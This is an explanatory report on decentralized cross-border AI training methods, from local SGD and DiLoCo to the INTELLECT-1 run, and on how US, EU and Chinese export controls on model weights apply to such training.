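# Decentralized cross-border AI training and national controls on model weights

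## Model weights, training and the controls that governments place on them

Decentralized training produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model on computers that belong to many independent owners, who cooperate over the internet. A large AI company ordinarily trains its models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that it owns or rents. In a decentralized run, the chips may belong to start-ups, small data centres or private individuals, and the run is cross-border if those owners are in more than one country. The organisers usually publish the finished model for anyone to download. Governments have begun to treat advanced models as goods whose export they may restrict. Such a restriction presupposes that someone inside the country has the model and might send it abroad. Whether that is true of a cross-border run depends on what a model consists of and how training produces it.

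### Weights, gradients and the stages of training

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a program that sets the order of the arithmetic and a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the output. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule, explains that the weights are the valuable part because developers often publish the program's design, and when they don't, a competitor may find it much easier to reverse-engineer the design than to train new weights. Anyone with a complete copy of the weights can run and modify the model without asking its developer.

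Training uses text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a passage, and a comparison with the real text gives the size of the error. The backward pass then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per weight. An optimisation procedure uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly, and the process repeats with the next batch of text. For a model with 1 billion weights, at the common precision of 32 bits per number, the gradient takes up 4 gigabytes, and training produces a new one at every step.

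Developers run this cycle in two stages. Pre-training comes first and is the larger stage, covering up to trillions of tokens of general text. Post-training starts from the pre-trained weights and shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores them, and the weight update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

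Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better than pre-training does. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that a computer that only generates attempts sends back text and scores and never has to send a gradient. They put the ratio of forward to backward passes as high as 1,000 to 1 in reinforcement learning, against 1 to 1 in pre-training. The ratio is lower in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which counts arithmetic, because a backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass. Generation still takes up more chip time, however, because memory speed limits it. A group that does only post-training also needs a model that somebody else has already pre-trained and released.

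### Measuring a training run

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes, in units of one FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that most later estimates follow. For each token, the forward pass uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so 4 more. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the total is

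C ≈ 6 × N × D.

At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, one of the first large pre-training runs over the internet. It had ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, so Epoch AI puts it at 6 × 10²² FLOP.

The 6 in the rule is rounded. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted every component of three of Meta's Llama 2 models separately and got totals 12 to 20 percent above the rule. Multipliers between 5 and 8 are typical, according to *Hugging Carbon* (2026). Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights on any one token, so for them N has to mean the active parameters, as it does in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). The same paper extends the count to reinforcement learning by adding two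 forward passes, one to generate the text and one through a reference copy of the model. On Kaplan's figures, that comes to about 10 operations per parameter per token. These differences don't change comparisons between runs whose sizes differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, but they could matter to a developer just below a legal threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain the EU's AI Act, let providers of ordinary dense models estimate training compute from parameters and tokens. The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent. For the most capable models, the total must include pre-training, post-training and the generation of private synthetic data. Providers can also multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and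 the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half of peak speed, or 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For a decentralized run, an outsider will usually have to rely on parameters and tokens, because publishers commonly state a model's size and the amount of training text, while the number of machines and how heavily they were used may not be public.

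### Why training sits in one building

The simplest way to use many chips at once is data parallelism, in which each group of chips gets a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. After every batch, the groups exchange gradients, average them and apply the same update, so all copies stay identical. The drawback is the time this exchange takes. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds to process and synchronisation inside a data centre takes 1 second, so communication takes up a fifth of the time. Over the public internet, synchronisation might take 60 seconds, and the chips would do useful work for only 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25 percent of the time.

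The problem is worse for larger models. Epoch AI estimates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Each update would take about 8 days to upload and download, and the run requires about 235,000 updates, so training would take about 5,000 years. By the same arithmetic, even the 1-billion-parameter model above would need 18 minutes per update. Developers therefore train large models in a single building, on chips connected by special high-speed links.

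Limits on electricity supply, however, favour spreading training across several sites. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few sites can draw that much from the grid, so the leading laboratories had already begun to split runs between data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. From 2023 onwards, researchers also developed low-communication training methods, which let copies of a model exchange far less data during training, in some cases 500 times less. These methods work equally well for a company with several data centres and for a large group of volunteers.

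Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which policy debates often treat as one thing. They define distributed training as training at several distant sites under one central organisation, and their example is GPT-4.5. Decentralized training, such as that of INTELLECT-1, uses computers contributed by a community and has no central coordinating body. A run like that of xAI's Grok 3, which one organisation carried out at one site, fits neither definition.

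The definition of decentralized training combines two conditions that do not always occur together, many independent owners and no central coordinator. INTELLECT-1 had many contributors, but a company organized it, and Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by the time they wrote. Because ownership is the condition that distinguishes actual runs, this report calls a run decentralized if its nodes (the participants' computers or groups of computers) belong to many independent owners, whether or not it has a coordinator (a person, company or protocol that admits nodes, assigns data and combines the updates). Epoch AI uses the term more loosely, applying it both to volunteers and to a technology giant that links its own data centres. The difference matters to governments because a company that trains in its own data centres is easy to identify and contact,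 and it alone decides who gets the weights.

Data parallelism matters for export law because every node holds a full copy of the model. A cross-border run that uses it puts the weights in several countries at the first synchronisation and improved versions there at every later one, so the weights cross borders many times before anyone publishes them.

### Open weights and weight controls

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Developers often release the weights but withhold the code and data, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", which traditionally requires all three. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a website or programming interface, so that customers never receive the weights (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls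 could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The company can then cut off a customer. It cannot do so after an open release, because people can copy and pass on the file indefinitely. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A licence may forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce one, and they cite the allegation that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes in breach of their licence.

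A weight control is a national rule that bans the transfer of model weights abroad or requires a licence or registration for it. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the US framework of January 2025 would have imposed the first such export controls. The government never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets China's draft rules of October 2026 as using prohibition, licensing and interim registration side by side. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft's restricted items include the weights of models above certain thresholds.

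A rule on weights is only one of the instruments that a state has. Between the manufacture of a chip and the use of a finished model there are six places where it can act:

- The chips. A state can license their sale, and the US rule of November 2026 extends licensing to chips bound for data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
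- The training run. A state can require a developer to report a run above a given size or to seek permission for it, provided that it can find the run. A site that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide.
- The holder of a complete copy. The law can forbid a person or company that has the weights to send them abroad.
- The publisher, who may be one of the holders or someone to whom a holder passed the file.
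- The hosting site. Most open models reach the public through a few repositories, above all Hugging Face, which in mid-2025 held more than 200,000 text-generating models. A state with power over the site can order it to take a file down, though not to retrieve the copies.
- The user. A state can forbid its residents to download or use a model. Individuals are hard to police, but anyone who wants to serve a large model to many people still needs costly hardware, most of it in data centres.

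Decentralized training affects some of these places more than others. It needs no conspicuous building, and it increases the number of parties that hold the weights, though in some recent designs no participant has a complete copy. It changes little for the publisher and the hosting site, because someone still has to put the file where the public can find it.

### Three separate claims

It is tempting to conclude that a run across many countries is simply beyond the reach of law. That conclusion bundles three claims.

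One possibility is that decentralized training escapes control, because no state can see or stop a run split among many participants in several jurisdictions. Epoch AI warns that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training runs over the internet staying far smaller than the leading laboratories' largest runs. A run may also fall outside a rule without evading it, because it is too small for the rule to cover. According to Shivam, one threshold in the Chinese draft is 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,700 times the compute used to train INTELLECT-1.

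Nobody can recall weights after release, whether a model was trained across borders or by one company in one building. The claim that publication escapes control is therefore not specific to decentralized training, and it does not settle whether a state could have prevented the release.

Kryś and colleagues raise the possibility that nobody would be answerable for training on a true peer-to-peer network, in which the nodes coordinate among themselves and there is "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". A run with a named coordinator is different because there is an obvious party to hold accountable, however many countries its nodes are in.

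Training and publication can each escape government control without the other. A registered company might train a model on nodes in ten countries and then post the weights under its own name. No single government could have supervised the training, but every government would know which company to address. Conversely, a thief might copy the weights of a closely supervised model from a single data centre and post them anonymously. A pseudonymous release hides the publisher's legal identity but may leave the coordinator and the hosting site identifiable.

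The following sections test each claim on its own evidence. The claim about training depends on how well decentralized runs work, how large they can grow and whether states can detect them. The claim about publication depends on what the controls of 2025 and 2026 cover. The claim about responsibility depends on who admitted the nodes, combined the updates and posted the weights in the runs so far.

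## How training was made to work over slow connections, 2019–2023

The time that one synchronisation takes in data parallelism depends on three numbers:

seconds per update = 2 × N × b ÷ B

N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits per parameter and B the connection speed in bits per second. The factor of 2 accounts for each node uploading a gradient as large as the model and downloading an average of the same size. Epoch AI uses its figure for home uploads, 60 megabits per second, in both directions. At 32 bits per parameter, nodes can exchange gradients for a model of 600 × 60 million ÷ (2 × 32), or about 560 million parameters, in ten minutes. Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million.

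DeepSeek-V3 is more than a thousand times too large for that. The formula gives 2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million seconds, the 8 days per update mentioned earlier. At that rate, the 235,000 updates needed to train on DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million would take 5,000 years. Adding nodes would not help, because each would still have to send and receive a full-sized gradient.

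A faster connection shortens training only in proportion to its speed. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay on the website of the decentralized-training company Pluralis Research, Long (2024) assumes about 200 megabits per second between volunteers and about 500 gigabits per second inside a data centre. At 200 megabits per second, the DeepSeek run would still take some 1,600 years. Volunteers can do little to increase bandwidth (B), so researchers looked for ways to exchange updates less often, make each update smaller, or divide the model so that nodes would not have to exchange full gradients.

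### Averaging less often

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts a model's weights slightly, once per batch. In local SGD, each node takes H such steps on its own copy of the model, then the nodes average their copies and continue from the average. Setting H = 1 gives ordinary data parallelism, while at the largest possible H the nodes average only once, at the end of training.

Researchers had used such schemes for neural networks before anyone knew whether ten nodes working separately would make ten times the progress of one. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that they do for strongly convex problems, where the error is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. With K nodes taking T steps each, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ (K × T), as it would if the nodes averaged after every step. This holds as long as H, the number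 of steps between averages, is at most on the order of √(T ÷ K). Beyond that, the copies can drift too far apart, because the bound on their average squared distance from the common mean grows with the square of H.

The error of a neural network does not have this simple shape. For that case Stich cites an analysis by Yu and colleagues, in which H may be only of the order of T^(1/4) ÷ K^(3/4). With a million steps and 100 nodes, and ignoring constants, the limit for convex problems is 100 steps between averages, while the limit for neural networks is a single step, which saves no communication. The theory of 2018 therefore offered little assurance that a language model could tolerate long periods of separate training, and only experiments could settle the question.

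### Volunteers' computers

Volunteer computing had already been used in other sciences. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, had more than 100,000 active participants and matched the fastest supercomputers in raw speed. Its organisers can split the work into independent pieces, so a volunteer only has to send back a result, but training a single model is harder to split up this way.

Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed training a model that could be split among volunteers' PCs. They planned for a thousand to a million ordinary PCs on 100-megabit connections, with 5 to 20 percent of the machines failing at least once a day. Their system, Learning@home, uses a mixture of experts, a model whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given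 input. Each PC holds some of the experts. To process an input, a computer selects suitable experts, finds the machines that hold them, sends them the input and takes a weighted average of the replies. If an expert does not reply, the computer leaves it out and rescales the weights of the others.

The machines find one another through a distributed hash table, a directory that they store jointly, as BitTorrent users do. No central server has to keep a list of members, which is one of the features that could later make a run hard to supervise. While a computer waits for replies, it starts processing other inputs, so a gradient may arrive after other updates have changed the weights it applies to. Ryabinin and Gusev expected a mixture of experts to be less affected by these stale gradients, because two inputs usually go to different experts.

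Ryabinin and Gusev deliberately kept their tests of Learning@home small and used no volunteers. On four graphics chips with artificial delays approaching 200 milliseconds, Learning@home kept nearly its full speed, while a conventional system that divided the model between the chips slowed down sharply. Results were similar on three rented machines in the western United States, the eastern United States and western Europe. The method also trained a digit-recognition network and a small language model under simulated delays and failures. Ryabinin and Gusev warned that a single expert returning corrupt numbers could spoil the entire network's output.

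A year later, a group from Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, with 40 volunteers, 30 of them Bengali speakers (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021, *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*). The run used a more conventional design in which every node held the whole model. Traffic stayed low partly because the model reuses the same weights in all its layers and so has only 17 million parameters. By the formula above, one exchange of its gradients takes about 18 seconds at 60 megabits per second.

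The organisers also used very large batches. Each node added up gradients at its own pace, and the nodes exchanged gradients and updated the weights only after all of them together had processed the target number of examples. This is mathematically the same as large-batch training in a data centre. Software assigned roles to the nodes according to their hardware, so one with a good connection but no graphics chip could average gradients from other nodes. The nodes averaged in small groups because, in earlier experiments with several hundred volunteers, at least one participant had network trouble in most rounds, and a single failure would have ruined an average taken across all the nodes.

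The volunteers contributed 91 devices, of which 15 to 35 were usually active at once, and the organisers added 16 rented cloud machines. The average volunteer device used 6.95 gigabytes of traffic per hour, about 15 megabits per second, which Diskin and colleagues compare to high-quality video streaming. Training sahajBERT took 8 days and was 1.8 times as fast as on a conventional set-up with eight data-centre chips. The model scored 95.5 on a test of recognising names in Bengali text and 92.0 on one of sorting news articles. XLM-R, a 560-million-parameter model trained on 500 data-centre chips, scored 96.5 and 90.1. XLM-R covers 100 languages, so sahajBERT probably did well partly because it specialised in one.

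sahajBERT was far from anonymous. The organisers admitted participants from an approved list, and a few permanently connected machines welcomed newcomers and stored copies of the model. In a later demonstration, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2022), in *Training Transformers Together*, trained a text-to-image model similar to OpenAI's DALL-E and invited viewers to join the run with whatever hardware they had.

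### Dividing a large model between nodes

The design of sahajBERT could not simply be scaled up to larger models, because each node had to store the whole model and traffic grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Pipeline parallelism avoids both problems by giving each node only some of the layers. In the forward pass, a node sends its activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, to the node that holds the next layers. In the backward pass, that node sends back the gradients of those activations.

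Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues showed in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) that this kind of communication takes less time relative to computation as the model grows. In their simplified analysis, each stage multiplies two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and passes on the n² numbers in the result. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the traffic by only four. They call this the square-cube law. The exponents differ in a Transformer, the architecture of most language models, but the arithmetic in the main layers still grows with the square of the width, while the activations grow only in proportion to it.

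Measurements showed that wider models kept chips busier over a slow connection. At 500 megabits per second, data-centre chips were busy 18 percent of the time with a small language model, 32 percent with a wider one and 82 percent with layers as wide as those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Adding a delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly the delay between continents, reduced these shares to 3, 15 and 60 percent. The connection was about eight times as fast as the typical home upload speed given by Epoch AI.

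An ordinary pipeline also stops when one machine fails. SWARM avoids this by assigning several nodes to each stage and choosing a route for each batch as the batch moves through the pipeline. A node that is twice as fast receives twice as much work, and if a node drops out, the others in its stage take over. Every five minutes, nodes can also move from a stage with too little work to one with too much. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using a 32-hour record of how many machines were available during an actual run. With rebalancing, the pipeline reached 96 percent of the best possible speed, compared with 83 percent without it.

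The main experiment trained a language model with 1.01 billion parameters on 400 low-power T4 chips, using cheap cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time. Over about four weeks, the model learned at a similar rate to the same model trained on 128 much stronger chips with conventional data parallelism. The result depended partly on the model's design, in which 16 successive layers shared one set of weights. Each node therefore did far more computation for every activation it sent, and the total computation equalled that of an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model. With shared layers, the T4 machines processed 17.6 examples per second and would have processed 19.2 on a perfect network, while with standard layers they processed 8.8 and would have processed 19.3.

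Long describes this as a twofold slowdown that compression and sharing can remove, and sees no fundamental technical obstacle to decentralized training. Some caution is warranted because SWARM needed a lot of bandwidth even with shared layers and compressed activations. Keeping a T4 fully occupied took about 320 megabits per second of upload and 400 of download, plus roughly 100 more for other traffic. In 2023, connections between cloud data centres could handle this, but many home connections could not.

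### DiLoCo

In late 2023 a team at Google DeepMind returned to local SGD and showed that a language model can be trained with each node taking hundreds of steps between synchronizations. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) was aimed at clusters of chips with poor connections between them, though each node in the experiments was one machine with 16 data-centre chips. In every round, each of the k nodes starts from the shared weights θ and takes H steps alone.

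1. Every node i copies the shared weights, so that θᵢ = θ.
2. Each node trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, is its pseudo-gradient, which summarises H steps of training in one list of numbers.
4. The nodes send in their pseudo-gradients and a server averages them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k.
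5. A second optimisation procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared weights: θ ← OuterOpt(θ, Δ).
6. The server sends out the new weights and the next round begins. After T rounds, each node has taken T × H steps and communicated T times.

If the outer optimiser simply subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the average of the nodes' copies, as in local SGD. That version performed poorly. Douillard and colleagues used Nesterov momentum instead, which keeps a running total v of past pseudo-gradients and moves the weights further in directions on which successive rounds agree. In its usual form, with the settings they chose, it reads

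v ← 0.9 × v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v)

Suppose one weight starts a run at 1.00 and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and the average is 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. With momentum, v becomes 0.08 and the new weight is 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072), or about 0.894, which is lower than either node's value.

AdamW stores two extra numbers for every weight, but the nodes do not exchange them. Exchanging them would have tripled the traffic without a significant gain.

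In the main experiment, eight nodes trained a 150-million-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text. The model first went through 24,000 steps of ordinary training, and then each node took 64,000 steps in 128 rounds of 500. The table compares DiLoCo with three other ways of training the same model, using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 15 corresponds to an even choice among 15 tokens, so lower is better.

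| Method | Text processed | Time | Exchanges between nodes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 1× | 1× | none | 16.23 |
| Eight nodes, exchange after every step | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| Eight nodes, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One node, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | none | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than nodes that exchanged gradients after every step, although it communicated 500 times less. Douillard and colleagues had tuned only the outer optimiser in the training recipe, which may have put the other method at some disadvantage. Doing the same amount of computation in one long sequence gave a perplexity 2 percent lower than DiLoCo's but took eight times as long. Running the nodes in parallel therefore saves time but uses computation somewhat less efficiently.

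Communicating less often also made the model worse. When the team varied H from 50 to 2,000, quality declined only slowly up to 1,000, where the nodes communicated 20 times less than at 50 and perplexity was 2.9 percent higher. The team chose 500 as a compromise.

Other experiments imitated a scattered run. The team gave each node a different kind of text, and the model was about as good as when every node received a random mixture. They then made each node miss half of its exchanges at random and carry on from its own weights, which raised perplexity by 2.1 percent. Changing the number of nodes during training made little difference as long as the total amount of computation stayed the same. These findings matter for training that relies on volunteers, who choose their own hours and sometimes lose their connections.

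DiLoCo was tested on models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, and Douillard and colleagues noted that the leading models of the time were about a thousand times larger. They suspected that DiLoCo would do even better at larger sizes, but called for tests. They plotted quality against training steps as a stand-in for elapsed time, and did not time a run over a slow connection. All nodes in the tests worked at the same speed. Increasing their number from 8 to 64 hardly improved the model, a weakness that later mattered in estimates of how far such runs can grow.

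### Making each update smaller

In the DeepSeek example, H = 500 would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. Each exchange would still take 8 days, so all of them would take more than ten years. Training a model of that size over home connections would also require smaller messages.

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. In a simple version, the sender picks a scale s, rounds each value to the nearest multiple of s and transmits only the multiplier, a small whole number. The receiver multiplies it by s to recover an approximation. With 8 bits there are 256 possible multipliers, and the message is a quarter of its 32-bit size. With 4 bits there are 16, and the message shrinks to an eighth. Rounding introduces an error of up to half of s in each value, and values much smaller than s become zero. Using fewer bits requires a coarser scale. Ryabinin and colleagues used 8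 bits in SWARM with little effect on learning. Some researchers have used as little as 1 bit, but according to Epoch AI nobody had shown by the end of 2025 that this works in large-scale training.

Sparsification sends only some of the values. A node may select the largest ones, which is known as top-k, or a random subset. Top-k keeps the most important changes, but the node must also send their positions. If a node sends the largest 1 percent of the gradient of a model with 1 billion parameters, each value takes 32 bits and its position another 30, so the message is about 52 times smaller than the full gradient rather than 100. With a random subset, sender and receiver can agree on the positions in advance, but the node leaves out many large values. In the DiLoCo experiments, dropping half of each pseudo-gradient raised perplexity by 0.4 percent, and dropping three quarters raised it by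 1.7 percent.

Error feedback reduces the damage from both. The node keeps a record e of everything that compression has removed so far and adds it to the next update before compressing again. If C stands for the compression and g for the new update, the node

- sends C(g + e), and
- sets e to (g + e) − C(g + e).

A change too small to send in one round accumulates in e until it is large enough. Nothing is permanently lost, but small corrections arrive late, after the weights have changed. Each node also has to store an extra list of numbers as long as the part of the model it trains, which is a burden for machines with little memory.

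Quantisation and sparsification can be combined. Researchers used CocktailSGD, which mixes the two, to fine-tune existing models of up to 20 billion parameters, and the later SparseLoCo method adds both to DiLoCo. In the DeepSeek example, sending 4-bit numbers shortens each exchange from 8 days to about one, so 470 exchanges take about 16 months. If each node also sends only a quarter of the values, with a one-bit flag for every parameter to mark which ones it kept, the message halves and the total falls to about eight months. These totals cover only communication, and the model would fill 2.7 terabytes of memory on every node. The DiLoCo team had tested only models of up to 400 million parameters.

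Far larger runs followed within a year. The INTELLECT-1 run trained a 10-billion-parameter model using DiLoCo and 8-bit quantisation. Kryś and colleagues report that another start-up, Nous Research, pre-trained at a similar scale using chips on different continents.

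## INTELLECT-1, a training run across three continents, 2024

Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, wanted many people to train and own AI models together. In April, Fortune (2024) reported the company's plan for a protocol through which anyone could contribute computing power, money or code and receive a share of the model. Prime Intellect started by repeating Google DeepMind's experiments with DiLoCo, which offered a way to do the training.

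### The reproduction of DiLoCo

In July 2024, *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) reported training a model with 150 million parameters on eight nodes that exchanged updates every 500 steps. After 88,000 steps its perplexity was 13.73, against 13.68 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation. Prime Intellect's nodes started from scratch, unlike DeepMind's, and DiLoCo caught up with data parallelism only at the very end. When the team stopped at 44,000 steps, DiLoCo was clearly worse. The abstract of a workshop version of the paper concludes that the method "is not necessarily a low-communication replacement" for data parallelism, because it gets less out of the same computation in a short run.

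The team then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four nodes. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52. DiLoCo reached 10.76 when the nodes exchanged updates every 125 steps and 11.14 when they did so every 500.

The team tested training across borders on servers at four commercial cloud providers, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each server had eight Nvidia H100s, the standard data-centre chip of the time, and the servers were connected at 127 to 935 megabits per second. They worked independently for about 67.5 minutes, then took 5 minutes on average to exchange updates, or 6.9 percent of the total time. The training was distributed across several countries but not yet decentralized, because Prime Intellect controlled all four servers.

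### How INTELLECT-1 worked

INTELLECT-1 had about ten times as many parameters. Pre-training lasted 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024, and covered 1 trillion tokens of English text and code. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) states that up to 14 nodes, each with eight H100s, worked at once in up to eight data centres across five countries in North America, Europe and Asia. Under the DiLoCo procedure, every node held the whole model and trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before exchanging updates with the others.

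In DeepMind's description of DiLoCo, a server averages the pseudo-gradients. Prime Intellect's nodes instead passed them around a ring, rounding each number to 8 bits for transmission. Each node added its own numbers to those it received and passed on the sum, until all of them had the average. A ring needs no server, but it is only as fast as its slowest connection, so Prime Intellect's software kept measuring the speeds between nodes and arranged the ring to make that connection as fast as possible.

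To round the numbers, the software divides the range within six standard deviations of their mean into 256 equal intervals. For each value, a node sends only the number of its interval. The receiving node converts it back to 32 bits before adding, because adding the rounded values directly would lose precision.

Exchanging updates once every 100 steps cuts traffic 100-fold, and sending 8-bit instead of 32-bit values cuts it by another factor of 4, for the 400-fold reduction the company advertised. In smaller experiments, the company had exchanged 8-bit updates every 500 steps, a 2,000-fold reduction, but it chose a more conservative setting for the large run.

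The nodes' connections ranged from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. At 500 megabits, exchanging 32-bit gradients for 10 billion parameters takes 2 × 10 billion × 32 ÷ 500 million seconds, or about 21 minutes. Ordinary data parallelism would require this after every step, and a step took 23 seconds, so the chips would have computed for less than 2 percent of the time. Exchanging 8-bit updates takes a little over 5 minutes at that speed, and the run did this once every 38 minutes.

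Actual exchanges took longer the further apart the nodes were. In the table, compute utilisation is the share of time the nodes spent training rather than exchanging updates. The last column gives the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that went into training the model.

| Location of nodes | Median exchange | Compute utilisation | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | none | 100% | 43.3% |
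| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Worldwide | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Most of the slowdown came from extending the run across the Atlantic, and adding Asia increased it only slightly. The median worldwide exchange took just under 8 minutes. The same report also gives a range of 1 to 7 minutes and a worldwide average of about 10. The average could plausibly be higher than the median because some exchanges took twice as long.

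These results were worse than Prime Intellect had expected. Its launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, had announced exchanges of less than a minute and 98 percent utilisation. An exchange takes about 40 seconds at 4 gigabits per second, a speed the company had reached between data centres in the United States, but the worldwide median corresponds to only about 340 megabits per second. Jaghouar and colleagues blame unreliable connections, which sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, and the private network service linking the nodes, which became a bottleneck between continents.

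### Nodes that came and went

The run began with 4 nodes and grew to 14 as contributors joined. The team chose a schedule that kept the learning rate constant until a final phase, so it did not have to decide in advance how long the run would last or how much computing power it would get.

Each new node downloaded the current model directly from one of the active nodes. The software let a node do this while the others kept training, by skipping its first round and sending an update of zeros, but this caused small spikes in the new nodes' error. The team therefore paused the whole run whenever a node joined, losing 30 to 60 minutes every few days.

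To detect failures, each node sent a signal to a central store every 2 seconds, and the software removed any node that sent none for 6 seconds. If a node failed in the middle of an exchange, the rest retried the exchange without it. This worked when nodes left one at a time. When 4 of 12 disappeared at once, training became unstable, and the team resumed from a saved copy of the model.

Unlike the July experiments, in which the nodes kept a shared directory and had no master node, the run used a central store and a private network. Such a network normally admits only machines that its administrator has approved. Both changes made the run easier to manage and more centralised.

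### Benchmark results and the missing baseline

Jaghouar and colleagues compared the finished model with models of similar size that other organisations had trained in data centres. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. The compute figures come from applying the 6 × N × D rule to the stated parameter and token counts.

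| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (10²² FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 | 8.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 6.3 | 26.2 | 78.2 | 47.6 | 4.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 | 9.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
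| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 15.6 | 54.8 | 82.6 | 59.8 | 24.3 |

INTELLECT-1 did better than Falcon-7B, which took about the same computation to train, on every test except HellaSwag. Its results against LLaMA-7B were mixed, although it used over 40 percent more computation. LLaMA-13B, which used 30 percent more computation than INTELLECT-1, was well ahead on all four tests. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) retested INTELLECT-1 with a different procedure in *Covenant-72B*, a report on a later and larger decentralized run. It scored below Llama 2 7B on all seven of their benchmarks, including MMLU (32.7 against 41.7).

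The comparison models all date from 2023, so INTELLECT-1 benefited from newer training data. Epoch AI may offer a fairer comparison. It scores INTELLECT-1 at about 98 on its index of general capability, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese programming model trained with a similar amount of computation at around the same time.

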